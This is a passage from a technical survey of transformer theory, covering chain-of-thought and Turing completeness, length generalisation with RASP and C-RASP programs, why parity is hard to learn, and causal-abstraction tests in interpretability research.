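Everything so far concerns a single forward pass. Composing permutations becomes easy if a model can write intermediate tokens and read them again, because it can write the current arrangement as a token after each instruction. The next arrangement depends only on the last one and the next instruction, so each pass only has to look up one entry in a table with 120 rows and one column per instruction. With one intermediate token per instruction, a network with a fixed number of layers can handle lists of any length, provided it can find the next instruction. This procedure also goes through the automaton's states one by one, which a single pass with few layers can't do.

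*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* proves that if each pass lies within TC⁰ and the number of intermediate tokens grows only with log n, the whole computation stays within TC⁰. With two possible tokens and n = 1,000, ten intermediate tokens can form only 1,024 sequences. A circuit can check all of these in parallel, testing whether each token in a sequence is the one the model would have written. For any fixed vocabulary, the number of sequences is polynomial in n, but it can still be very large. With GPT-3's vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens.

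With unlimited intermediate tokens, transformers are Turing-complete, which means that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that simulates it. Brösamle and Eckstein use the chain of thought as a log of the machine's steps. One token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moves along the tape, and further tokens record its position in binary. The log never stores the whole tape, so to read cell 7, for example, attention retrieves the symbol written at the machine's most recent step there. If there was no such step, the cell still holds its original contents. A feed-forward layer then looks up the machine's next step.

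### Universal and finite

A language model with fixed weights, a fixed number of bits and a window of K tokens has finitely many contexts, so it is a finite Markov chain. Turing machines can use an unlimited amount of tape, and no finite chain can simulate all of their computations. The theorems that show transformers are Turing-complete therefore apply to different models, whose context can grow without limit and whose precision or network size can usually grow too.

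Any program, including a Turing machine, is a Markov chain if its state includes everything in its memory, so being a Markov chain does not rule out universal computation. A Turing machine has infinitely many states because its tape has no limit, and a transformer with an unlimited context also has infinitely many, one for each possible string.

The known constructions differ in what has to grow. Merrill and Sabharwal's efficient 2024 construction relies on hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) extends the result to softmax attention in a network of fixed size, using the counting language C-RASP. The table takes its growth rates from Brösamle and Eckstein's comparison and leaves out constant factors. In it, t is the number of steps the Turing machine takes and s is the number of tape cells it uses.

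| Construction | Attention | Layers | Bits per number | Tokens written | Longest context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | Fixed | log t | t | t |
| *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* | Softmax | Fixed | t | Exponential in t | Exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | log t | log log t | t | t |
| The same, with summaries | Softmax | log s | log log s | t | s |

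This construction shows that softmax attention with a fixed network can be universal in principle, but nobody could run it for long. It stores the tape as a count, and a count that encodes 100 bits can be as large as 2¹⁰⁰. The number of tokens therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps, and a computation of a million steps would need more than 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them.

Brösamle and Eckstein come closer to real models because they let the network's size grow instead of its numerical precision. Most vectors in their hard-attention version contain only −1, 0 and 1, and the best attention score is always well above the next best. Multiplying the scores by a moderate factor then makes softmax behave almost like hard attention, even after rounding. In earlier constructions, the gap between scores shrinks as the context grows, so the factor would have to grow too. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate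 that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, whereas rounding can break earlier constructions at short lengths even with 32 bits.

However, these constructions use a separate network for each time limit. Each network is finite, and only the family as a whole is universal. A single network run with a fixed context window is a finite Markov chain, like any other language model.

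If a model periodically summarizes its work, a fixed context window limits how much memory the computation can use at once but not how many steps it can take. The model writes down the current contents of the tape, discards the rest of the log and continues from there. A billion steps on a tape of 1,000 cells then need a context proportional to 1,000 rather than to a billion.

Universality theorems show that a mechanism is possible without making it likely, so they don't show that a trained model simulates a Turing machine when it reasons. They do refute the claim that there are computations an ordinary computer can carry out but an architecture built from next-token predictions can't, even in principle.

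### The "hallucination stations" argument

Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka draw a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Hallucination Stations* (2025). The news site Futurism reported it as a mathematical proof that language models can't carry out tasks beyond a fairly low level of complexity. The argument goes like this:

1. To process a prompt of N tokens, a transformer performs a number of operations roughly proportional to N², whatever the prompt asks for.
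2. Some tasks that fit into such a prompt need more operations than that.
3. So the model can't carry out these tasks correctly, and its answers to them will be wrong.
4. For the same reason, it can't check whether someone else has carried them out correctly.

The first premise is right for standard attention with a fixed network. The second follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. It shows that computers can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. If the model has to answer in a single forward pass, no choice of weights gives the right answer to every instance of a task that needs more time than the pass allows. This containment argument is sound and needs no unproved conjecture.

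But the number of operations a task takes is a poor guide to how hard it is for one pass. Multiplying two 100×100 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications. The prompt contains 20,000 numbers, and even at one token each, a single attention head compares about 200 million pairs of positions, so the network has more than enough operations. The multiplications also don't depend on each other, so threshold circuits can do them in parallel. Composing n permutations takes only n − 1 steps, far fewer than N², but it probably exceeds a single pass at large n because too many steps have to happen one after another.

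The larger gap is between the first premise and the conclusion. A limit on the work per token limits the whole task only if the number of tokens is also limited. GPT-3 performs about 350 billion operations per token, so a run of 100,000 tokens takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, because each step is still bounded and the models write too few intermediate tokens for many complex tasks. The bound on each step proves little, since a processor also does large computations through many small instructions. The shortage of tokens is a real constraint, but it depends on the task and on the token budget, which no theorem fixes. A task that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps by every method is also beyond any ordinary computer.

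Tools weaken the inference further. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* considers the task of deciding whether a path leads from one point in a network of N points to another. If TC⁰ doesn't contain NL, a model within TC⁰ can't always do this with only logarithmically many intermediate tokens. But a short search program can do it by calling a model that only answers whether one given point links directly to another, a question well within AC⁰. For 1,000 points, the program makes at most a million such queries and stores a few thousand bits. The program does most of the computation here, but a model that can write and run code can supply the program itself. Vishal Sikka accepts the general point, and told Wired that the limitation applies to a pure language model but that people can build components around it to overcome it.

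The third step also treats every failure as a false answer. A model with bounded computation could answer "I don't know", as OpenAI researchers pointed out in a passage that Futurism quotes.

Reliability is a better reason to worry about long runs. The universality theorems assume every token is correct. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, and nothing catches its mistakes, only about 1 in 22,000 runs of 100,000 steps will be free of them. This limit comes from the model's error rate, which training can change, rather than from a result about complexity classes.

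Outside checks can keep such errors from accumulating, and they are also a reason to doubt the claim about verification. A proof checker such as Lean tests each step of a formal proof separately, so the model that found the proof doesn't have to verify it in one pass, or at all. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems, some with Lean proofs. According to Aaronson, its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, with roughly three hours of heavy computation on each. The model failed on about nine in ten, but the problems it solved are far more complex than anything the per-token bound was supposed to allow.

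## Do expressivity theorems predict what training finds?

Some expressivity theorems do predict what training finds, at least for small transformers trained on a single task. The best evidence comes from length generalisation, which means giving correct outputs on inputs longer than any seen in training. The most successful predictions depend on whether the function has a short program in a language that mirrors attention, rather than on whether some setting of the weights computes it.

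### Why longer inputs are a good test

A network trained on every string of up to 10 bits could have memorised all 2,046 answers. Those answers don't cover strings of 11 bits, whereas a rule such as "count the 1s and compare them with the 0s" works at any length. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, point out that a transformer can extend a rule to longer inputs without further learning. Without position information, a single setting of the weights defines a function on inputs of every length.

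The simplest example is counting. The network receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and has to write 2, 3, 4, 5. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. When every training sequence had the same length, it didn't generalise at all, presumably because a shortcut such as stopping after a fixed number of tokens fit the data just as well.

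Success on inputs longer than those in training shows that a network isn't just using a lookup table limited to the training lengths, but it doesn't show which rule the network uses or that the rule will keep working. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang and colleagues note that the known successes are partial, such as generalizing from length 50 to 150 or from 40 to 500, and that performance gets worse at long enough lengths.

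### A program for "more a's than b's"

RASP is a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. A RASP program turns a sequence into another sequence of the same length. Some of its operations change each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. Others, like an attention head, compare every pair of positions with a test such as "these two tokens are equal", then average the values at the positions that pass. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

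C-RASP, the counting language that Jiang and colleagues used in their verification experiments, replaces the averages with counts of how many positions so far meet a condition. A program can add, subtract and compare these counts. Three lines are enough to decide whether a string has more a's than b's:

A(i) = the number of a's up to position i

B(i) = the number of b's up to position i

M(i) = true if A(i) > B(i), and false otherwise

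On the string abbaa, the program computes the following values. The answer for the whole string is the last value of M.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | b | a | a |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M | true | false | false | false | true |
| (A − B)/i | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/5 |

The last row shows how a transformer could run this program, with each a represented as +1 and each b as −1. A head that attends equally to all positions so far computes the average of these values, (A − B)/i, and a feed-forward layer tests whether the average is positive. The same weights would work at every length if this test were exact. But according to *The Transformer Cookbook* by Yang and colleagues, feed-forward layers can only approximate a test for positive numbers, and in a string of 1,001 symbols a positive average can be as small as 1/1,001.

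A program for parity could also begin by counting the 1s, but C-RASP has no operation that tests whether a count is odd.

### The conjecture

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short program solves the task at all lengths and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that is wrong on longer inputs. RASP itself allows any function of a number as a single step, including testing whether it is odd or even, so they used a restricted version, RASP-L, which has only small whole numbers. RASP-L can compare positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't, for example, halve a position number, because position vectors that allow halving for 20 tokens may not work for 50.

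| Task | Do they have a short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Almost perfect at twice the training length |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training on lengths up to 10 |
| Copy a string without repeated tokens | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training on lengths up to 40 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training on lengths up to 35 or more |
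| Copy a string with repeated tokens | No | Fails |
| Add decimal numbers | No | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | No | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |

The results in a table like this could depend on which tasks were chosen. Zhou and colleagues' interventions are more convincing because they changed how a task was written and predicted the effect. For parity, they labelled the input positions and had the network write down the running parity after each 1, so that each step has a short program. Most networks trained on lengths above 35 then solved inputs of length 50. For addition, they wrote the digits of the sum in reverse order, again with labels, and networks generalised to 50 digits, even with the longest possible chains of carries. For finding the most frequent symbol, they designed intermediate steps that seem natural to people but need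 a longer program than the original task, and these steps made the results worse.

Zhou and colleagues' conjecture is about the trained model's behaviour, and they don't claim that its weights resemble those of the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether short programs are easy to learn, because a large network with random initial weights probably mixes many computations chaotically until one of them starts to help.

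### A theorem about an idealised learner

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) proves a formal version of the conjecture. For each context length n, its learner selects a transformer by two criteria rather than by gradient descent. The transformer must give the right output on every input of up to n/2 tokens, and it must have nearly the smallest possible penalty. The penalty grows with the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and how much attention between distant positions depends on position alone.

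If the task has a C-RASP program that uses only periodic or local position information, then once n exceeds some length N₀, every transformer the learner picks is also right on inputs of length between n/2 and n. The proof relies on the penalty, which leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, so once the training inputs are long enough to include a failure of each, only correct algorithms remain. The proof does not give a value for N₀.

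To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens. They chose the training settings based on performance at lengths up to 100, so only the results for lengths 101 to 150 are an independent test. They found programs for 13 of 17 regular languages and proved that the other four have none. The networks generalised on the 13 and failed on languages without a program. Results on eight algorithmic tasks also matched the theory.

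One surprising failure is on the task of deciding whether the last symbol other than e is a b, which a two-state automaton can do. This language is star-free, so hard-attention transformers can recognise it by attending to the right symbol, but a softmax head has to keep almost all its attention on that symbol, however many others come before it. Circuit classes don't separate the successes from the failures either, since all the tasks are in TC⁰. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains that transformers can represent tasks without a C-RASP program, but need more parameters or larger weights as inputs get longer, so a learner biased towards simple solutions won't find one that works at all lengths.

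*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. The paper compares the language of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa with the language of strings built from ab and aabb. Both are star-free and have small automata, yet transformers generalise very differently on them.

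Tracking the number of a's minus the number of b's shows roughly why. In the first language, this difference reaches −2 exactly once each time it falls below zero, so a program can check that it has reached −2 as often as it has climbed back to zero. In the second, the difference may or may not reach 2 each time it rises above zero, so the totals can't show whether it reached 2 twice during a single rise, which isn't allowed.

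### How long must the training strings be?

No algorithm can compute a training length that suffices for all C-RASP programs of a given size. If a length N is sufficient, any two programs of that size that aren't equivalent must disagree on some string of at most N symbols. If we could compute N, we could therefore decide whether two programs are equivalent by running both on every string up to that length. Yang and colleagues prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can decide this, even for programs that nest one count inside another only once.

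Not every program needs long training strings. For programs without nested counts, such as the one for "more a's than b's", Yang and colleagues cite a proof by Chen, Ma and Li that the necessary length is at most polynomial in the largest number written in the program.

A bound also exists for programs that add counts but never subtract them, which express the same languages as fixed-precision softmax transformers. The strings a learner needs to see are at most exponentially long in the program's size, and some programs require strings that long. For example, "at least 1,000 a's" is a short program, because 1,000 takes only 10 bits to write. But to tell it apart from "at least 1,001 a's", the learner has to see a string with exactly 1,000 a's.

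Program size also explains an apparent counterexample to the conjecture. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers parity for strings with at most k a's. This task has a C-RASP program for every k, yet transformers fail to generalise even at k = 50. The program can list the allowed counts, such as 0, 2 and 4 for k = 4, but this list grows with k, whereas a program for "more than k a's" only has to store k in binary. The paper proves that a number of training strings exponential in the program's size is enough. This makes the bound exponential in k for limited parity but only polynomial in k for "more than k a's", and in the paper's experiments networks generalised much better on the second kind of task. If the bound were exactly 2ᵏ, it would be about 10¹⁵ strings at k = 50. Because this is an upper bound, it is consistent with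 the failures but doesn't prove that learning needs so many examples.

All these bounds assume that the learner sees either every string up to the given length or a carefully chosen set. In October 2026, Henry and colleagues analysed random samples instead, using a small "teacher" network that defines the task and a larger "student" that learns it. If two fixed-precision transformers agree on all strings up to some length C, they agree on every string. Random strings of length C rarely contain the informative sequence of events, so with an alphabet of s symbols they should be about s · C long. For s = 2 and C = 20, the guaranteed chance that a random string contains this sequence is about one in a million at length 20 but more than one half at length 40. Doubling the length can therefore help more than collecting thousands of times as many strings. In their experiments, longer strings often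 helped more than a larger number of short ones. Larger teachers required longer strings and more of them. The size of the student mattered little.

An engineer can't yet use the theory to choose a length. One of Henry and colleagues' two formulas for C contains the factor Fᵈ⁺¹, where F is the number of values the number format allows and d is the width of a head. With 32-bit numbers and d = 64, that factor alone is about 10⁶²⁶. The other formula doesn't have this factor, but it too has a constant that depends on the number format. The theory also doesn't cover the language "more a's than b's", on which transformers generalise well.

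### Why parity is expressible but hard to learn

Some softmax transformers can compute parity, so a lack of expressive power can't explain why parity is hard to learn. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, looked for an obstacle to training instead.

Average sensitivity is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity on 100 bits has an average sensitivity of 100. For "more 1s than 0s" it is about 8, because flipping one bit changes the answer only when the counts are nearly equal. For "is the first bit 1?" it is 1.

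Attention averages over positions, so flipping one of n input bits usually changes the result by only about 1/n. Parity changes whenever any bit flips, so a transformer that computes it has to magnify these small differences, and with weights of bounded size it has to magnify them more as n grows. Layer normalisation can do this, but the network then magnifies small errors in the weights too. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer computes parity, even a tiny random change to its weights causes a large error on long enough inputs. With the two answers written as +1 and −1, the mean squared error is close to 1 for wide networks, which is no better than always answering 0.

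The right weights therefore sit in a very narrow valley of the loss, the error that training reduces. A network with nearly the right weights can do well on short inputs and still fail on long ones, even if the exact weights would work at every length.

Hahn and Rofin trained networks on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and measured sharpness, which is how much random changes to the weights altered the outputs. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with input length. For three less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. When networks learned parity on 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. When the network instead wrote the running parity after each bit, sharpness stayed low even at a length of about 300, because each step depends on only two bits.

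The theorem also helps explain which functions networks learn when several fit the training data. Hahn and Rofin trained networks on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs, labeled by a random function. On the remaining inputs, the networks gave answers that made the whole function less sensitive than the original.

These results concern the shape of the loss for transformers without masking, not the path training takes through it. A different training method can also change the outcome. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn the parity of a hidden subset of its input bits if training first includes the intermediate steps and then gradually removes them. The trained network answers in a single step. However, its activation function already returns 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, so training mainly has to identify which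 bits to add.

### Turning trained networks back into programs

A network could generalise exactly where the conjecture predicts and still use some other method. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested this by extracting programs from the weights of small trained transformers. Their method rewrites the network itself, unlike automaton extraction.

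The rewriting gives each route through the network its own variable in D-RASP, a version of RASP with softmax attention. It is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalisation. The number of lines grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Huang and colleagues then removed every part that hardly affected the outputs and, where they could, replaced the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "previous position". For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, a one-layer network became a program of 56 lines and a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines. Simplification reduced both to the same three-line program, which counts how often each symbol has occurred and chooses the most common one.

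They measured faithfulness as the share of inputs on which the program and the network made the same prediction at every position that counted in training, and required at least 90%.

| Networks | Short program found |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, generalised to longer inputs | 8 of 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks, didn't generalise | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, generalised to longer inputs | 9 of 14 |
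| Formal languages, didn't generalise | 0 of 3 |

The program for copying strings without repeats was an induction head. For brackets of one type nested up to four deep, the network attended equally to every symbol so far, including the marker at the start of the string. There is only one marker, so its share of the attention served as a unit for measuring depth. The network allowed another opening bracket if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones was less than four times the marker's share. For maximum depths of 2 and 12, the networks used more complicated versions with unequal attention, another example of the variety of algorithms that training finds.

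This is the most direct evidence that generalising networks often run short programs, but the contrast with non-generalising networks is partly due to the test's design. Huang and colleagues compared programs and networks on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including lengths at which the non-generalising networks fail, and no short program is likely to reproduce those mistakes. When they used only the training lengths, they extracted programs from some of the non-generalising networks but not from others.

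The method also failed on five languages where the networks generalised. In at least one case, the language with nesting up to three deep, a linear operation couldn't replace the layer normalisation. Even a successful program may disagree with its network on up to a tenth of inputs. Each network was small and trained on a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short program, though parts of it, such as induction heads, may have one.

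### What makes a theorem predictive

The Markov chain theorem is true of every language model, so it can't distinguish networks that generalise from those that don't. C-RASP can make this distinction because it excludes many functions that transformers can express. However, the functions it excludes have to be ones that trained transformers struggle to learn. Finding the last symbol other than e looks easy with hard attention, and parity looks easy in unrestricted RASP, but trained transformers struggle with both.

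To predict what training finds, we also need to know how large a program is, not just whether one exists, as parity with at most 50 a's shows. That size has to be measured in a language where it reflects what is difficult for a transformer. For instance, a temporal formula for a string of exactly 1,000 a's needs about 1,000 nested operators, which would suggest that a transformer needs 1,000 layers. A C-RASP program needs only one count, and Zetzsche and colleagues report that one layer is enough in experiments.

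To predict what training finds, we must also combine the theorem with an account of which solution training tends to reach. Huang and colleagues' penalty and Hahn and Rofin's narrow valleys each provide a simplified account. Neither models gradient descent step by step, so for now the theory is better at predicting which tasks transformers will generalise on than how much training they will need.

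## What would show that a network runs a particular algorithm?

A network that still gives correct outputs on much longer inputs probably follows a general rule, but several algorithms can carry out the same rule. To show that the network runs a particular algorithm, we have to match its internal states to the algorithm's variables. Philosophers noticed decades ago that such matches can be so easy to find that they are weak evidence.

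### Can a rock run a program?

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system runs every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. John Searle argued in 1992 that any sufficiently complex object runs any program under some description. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes both claims and asks why a rock doesn't then compute everything.

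We can match even a rock to a run of an automaton if we choose the mapping between their states afterwards. When the two-state parity automaton reads 110, it starts in "even" and then goes through "odd", "even" and "even". A rock slowly warming in the sun is in a different physical state at each of four moments. If we label its second state "odd" and the other three "even", the rock goes through the automaton's states in the right order. Other labels would match the same rock to any of the 16 possible sequences. But we can only choose the labels if we already know the sequence, so the rock contributes nothing to computing it.

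David Chalmers replied that a mapping must also hold for what would have happened under other conditions. If the second bit had been 0, the automaton would have stayed in "odd", and nothing about the rock corresponds to this. Chalmers also required the system to have separate parts that match the parts of the computation's state and affect each other in the same way. These requirements exclude the rock as labelled above. However, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that Putnam's argument can extend even to what would have happened under other conditions if we may define physical states however we like, for example by counting a long list of alternatives as one state.

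### Swapping a partial sum

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop Chalmers's reply into a precise definition. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. A map τ translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

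τ(the result of running L under i) = the result of running H under ω(i).

If a network runs a particular algorithm, changing the network and translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as translating the change and running the algorithm with it. Input–output equivalence requires this only for changes to the input.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the test with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at some location, and then adds z. We run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then repeat the first run with the stored value from the second. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

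One swap isn't enough, because other hypotheses may predict the same output. In this example, storing x + z or y + z would also give 12. Copying from a run on (4, 0, 9) distinguishes these hypotheses.

| What the location stores | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output after copying from (4, 0, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 7 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 10 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |
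| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

The 1,000 possible inputs give a million ordered pairs of runs. The interchange intervention accuracy, or agreement score, is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. A location with no effect on the output would still score 6.7%, because x + y is the same in both runs for that share of pairs. On a task with only two possible answers, guessing can score about 50%.

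*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies this test to GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. For each layer, it scores five hypotheses about which numbers the network has added so far: none, one of the three possible pairs, or all three.

### When neurons mix the variables

The test is harder if no single neuron stores x + y. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with s short for x + y:

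u = s + 2z and v = 2s − z.

The next layer outputs (3u + v)/5, which equals s + z. On (1, 2, 3), u is 9 and v is 3. On (4, 0, 9), u is 22 and v is −1. Copying only u from the second run into the first gives an output of 13.8, and copying only v gives 5.2. Neither matches the predicted output of 7, although the network does compute x + y. To replace s with 4 while keeping z at 3, we have to set u to 10 and v to 5, which gives 7.

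Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function φ that gives a layer's vector new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates, then apply the inverse of φ to return to the original ones. Distributed alignment search trains φ to maximize the agreement score.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to take two pairs of objects and answer "true" if the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The obvious algorithm tests each pair for equality and then compares the results. Earlier experiments had found no separate groups of neurons that matched this algorithm's variables, but did find a match after rotating the coordinates.

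### Any network, any algorithm

A rotation is a modest change of viewpoint, but the definition allows any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without restrictions on φ, a network matches every algorithm for its task perfectly if five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all strings can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
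- At every layer, each possible output has some internal vector that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to assign one to each of the algorithm's variables and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right output for every input.

The second assumption fails for the two-neuron layer above, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give the same values of u and v but different values of x + z. No map can recover x + z from that layer, so the test applied there can rule out an algorithm that needs x + z. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy the assumption if their numbers have unlimited precision.

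We can illustrate the proof with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z, and keeps all three in some layer. We want to match it to an algorithm that first computes x + z and then adds y, however the network computes the sum. We choose φ so that each new coordinate alone identifies the whole input, and we assign the first coordinate to x + z. In an ordinary run, all the coordinates identify the same input, and the inverse of φ returns the original vector.

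We copy the first coordinate from a run on (4, 0, 9) into a run on (1, 2, 3). The first coordinate then identifies one input and the others identify another, which never happens in an ordinary run, so the inverse of φ can send this mixture to any unused vector. The algorithm predicts 4 + 9 + 2 = 15, so we choose an unused vector that the network turns into 15. With 1,000 inputs there are 999,000 such mixtures, and we can choose a suitable vector for each. In the general proof, the mixtures can be listed one by one but the vectors that give each output are too numerous to list, so there is always an unused one.

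The map now contains the algorithm's 999,000 answers, which we worked out in advance, much as Block's machine contains replies that its programmers wrote. The network only has to turn the chosen vector into the chosen output. For networks that meet the assumptions, causal abstraction with unrestricted maps therefore adds almost nothing to input–output equivalence.

The proof does not show that anyone could find such a map, and it relies on unlimited precision. A single 16-bit coordinate can distinguish at most 65,536 inputs, although several coordinates together could distinguish more.

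### Untrained networks pass the test

Sutter and colleagues' experiments show that powerful maps can also produce misleading matches in practice. They trained small networks on the task with two pairs of objects. With rotation-like linear maps, the agreement score for the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which could mean the network had finished using the two equality tests by then. With flexible non-linear maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible map also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

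They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses its answer by checking whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. With non-linear maps, it matched randomly initialised models of every size almost perfectly. It also matched trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task.

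These models violate the assumption that the network gives the right outputs, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but the explanation is probably similar. A random network still carries information about its input from layer to layer, and a flexible map can learn to compute the answer from this information and output a vector that makes the network produce it.

The exception was an algorithm that stores the first object of the first pair and computes everything else in one step. Its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the layer contained the necessary information but the map wasn't powerful enough to use it. A low score may therefore reflect a weak map rather than the absence of the algorithm.

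### Several circuits in one network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and for algorithms that match its internal states under interchange interventions.

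Neither search gave a unique result. Several circuits reproduced the outputs perfectly, and each had several consistent interpretations. More than one algorithm reached an agreement score of 100%, and the same algorithm matched several parts of the network. Some of this variety may be harmless. A neuron that is active only when both inputs are false computes "neither", but if we swap the labels for active and inactive, it computes "or". It is harder to explain two circuits that use different neurons as the same computation with different labels.

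*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of a network with two internal parts, A and B. Each copies an input bit X, and the network outputs A OR B. We can delete either part without changing the output, so A alone and B alone are both sufficient circuits. They are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. But if we set A to 0 when X is 1, the full network still outputs 1 because B is 1, while the circuit that contains only A outputs 0. The same test on B rules out the other small circuit. Interventions on single parts therefore show that the network uses both.

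Networks trained on the same task can also differ. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 recurrent networks learned to compute running parity with perfect accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the parity, judged by a swap success rate above 90%, had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

The problem also occurs outside toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence of it in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

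### Should the map be linear?

The most common remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. If a simple linear operation can read a variable, later layers can probably read it easily too. The Pythia results give this restriction some support. In the 410-million-parameter model, a large non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model learned the task. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

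However, linear maps can miss a variable that the network uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite recurrent networks that repeat sequences. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the vector, so no rotation separates the symbols at different positions. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. The circles that networks use for modular addition are less of a problem, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains each circle.

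Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron g that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. No later layer reads it. Another direction, n, determines the verb, which is "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive.

In this example, "The man next to the counter" might give g = −1 and n = −0.5, and the same phrase with "woman" might give g = 1 and n = −0.5. A 45-degree rotation gives the new coordinates (g + n)/√2 and (n − g)/√2. If we copy the first of these from the "woman" run into the "man" run and rotate back, we get g = 0 and n = 0.5, so the model writes "are". It looks as if a feminine subject makes the verb plural, although the model ignores g, because the copied coordinate combines g, which detects gender, with n, which controls the verb.

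Running the model normally would reveal this illusion, because it still outputs "is" after "woman". But Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that distributed alignment search, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, also finds such "parasite features" in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network runs it, even with linear maps.

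### How complicated may the map be?

A second remedy is to allow non-linear maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's internal vectors. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the vectors. Proposed solutions included measuring how much a probe can memorise and how long its description is. Sutter and colleagues (2025) write that the debate never ended in agreement, and they see no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a higher score justifies.

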